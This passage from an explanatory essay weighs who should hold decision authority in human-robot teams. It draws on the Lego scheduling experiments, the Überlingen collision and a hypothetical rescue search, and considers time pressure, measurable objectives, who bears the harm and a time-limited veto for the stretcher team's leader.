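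Überlingen was a single accident with several causes, so it can't show how often machines or people choose better. The Tupolev's crew reasonably trusted a controller who could see both aircraft on his radar. But even sensible people can make incompatible choices when each has to guess whom the others will obey, which is a reason to settle beforehand who has authority.

### Time pressure, measurement and harm

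The Lego experiments and the collision differ in ways that affect how far their lessons apply to other joint tasks.

| | Lego team | Überlingen | Damaged building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Minutes | 36 seconds | Minutes at the plastic sheet, seconds if the ceiling moves |
| Objective | Finish quickly | Keep the aircraft apart | Find survivors without losing rescuers |
| Who bears the harm | The team loses a few minutes | Crews and passengers | Survivors, the stretcher team and perhaps the robot's owner |

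*Time pressure* is a reason to decide early who has authority, but not always a reason to give it to the machine. In the Überlingen collision, almost any clear rule would have been better than leaving the pilots to choose. In the laboratory, the robot did better mainly because it planned quickly, which matters less when the team has an hour to spare. A fire service, for example, could plan on the way to the building, so the 315 seconds that participants spent planning wouldn't delay the search.

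A *measurable objective* lets designers find out who decides better before they assign authority. The Lego team's speed and the vertical distance between two aircraft are easy to measure. The operator and the robot could likewise test which of them better predicts how long it takes to reach the rear rooms. But everyone agreed on the objectives in the Lego and Überlingen cases, so those cases provide little evidence about who should decide which risks are worth taking.

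The evidence is thinnest on *who bears the harm*, because none of these studies varied it. The Lego participants may have given up the decision easily because a bad schedule would hardly have affected them. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that workers whose livelihoods are at stake might feel differently, and they call for studies in real factories and over longer periods. People with a great deal to lose can still decide badly. The Tupolev's pilots, whose own lives were at stake, deferred to a controller who was safe on the ground.

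The people at risk may also have no part in the dialogue. The Tupolev's passengers had no say, and neither does a survivor behind a wall. The stretcher team could have a say. It will suffer if the operator and the robot agree on a route that is unsafe to walk, yet their dialogue mentions it only when describing corridor B. It seems sensible to let the team's leader veto any route the team has to use. The veto would need a time limit, because a veto that arrived after the robot had moved would again create two conflicting instructions.
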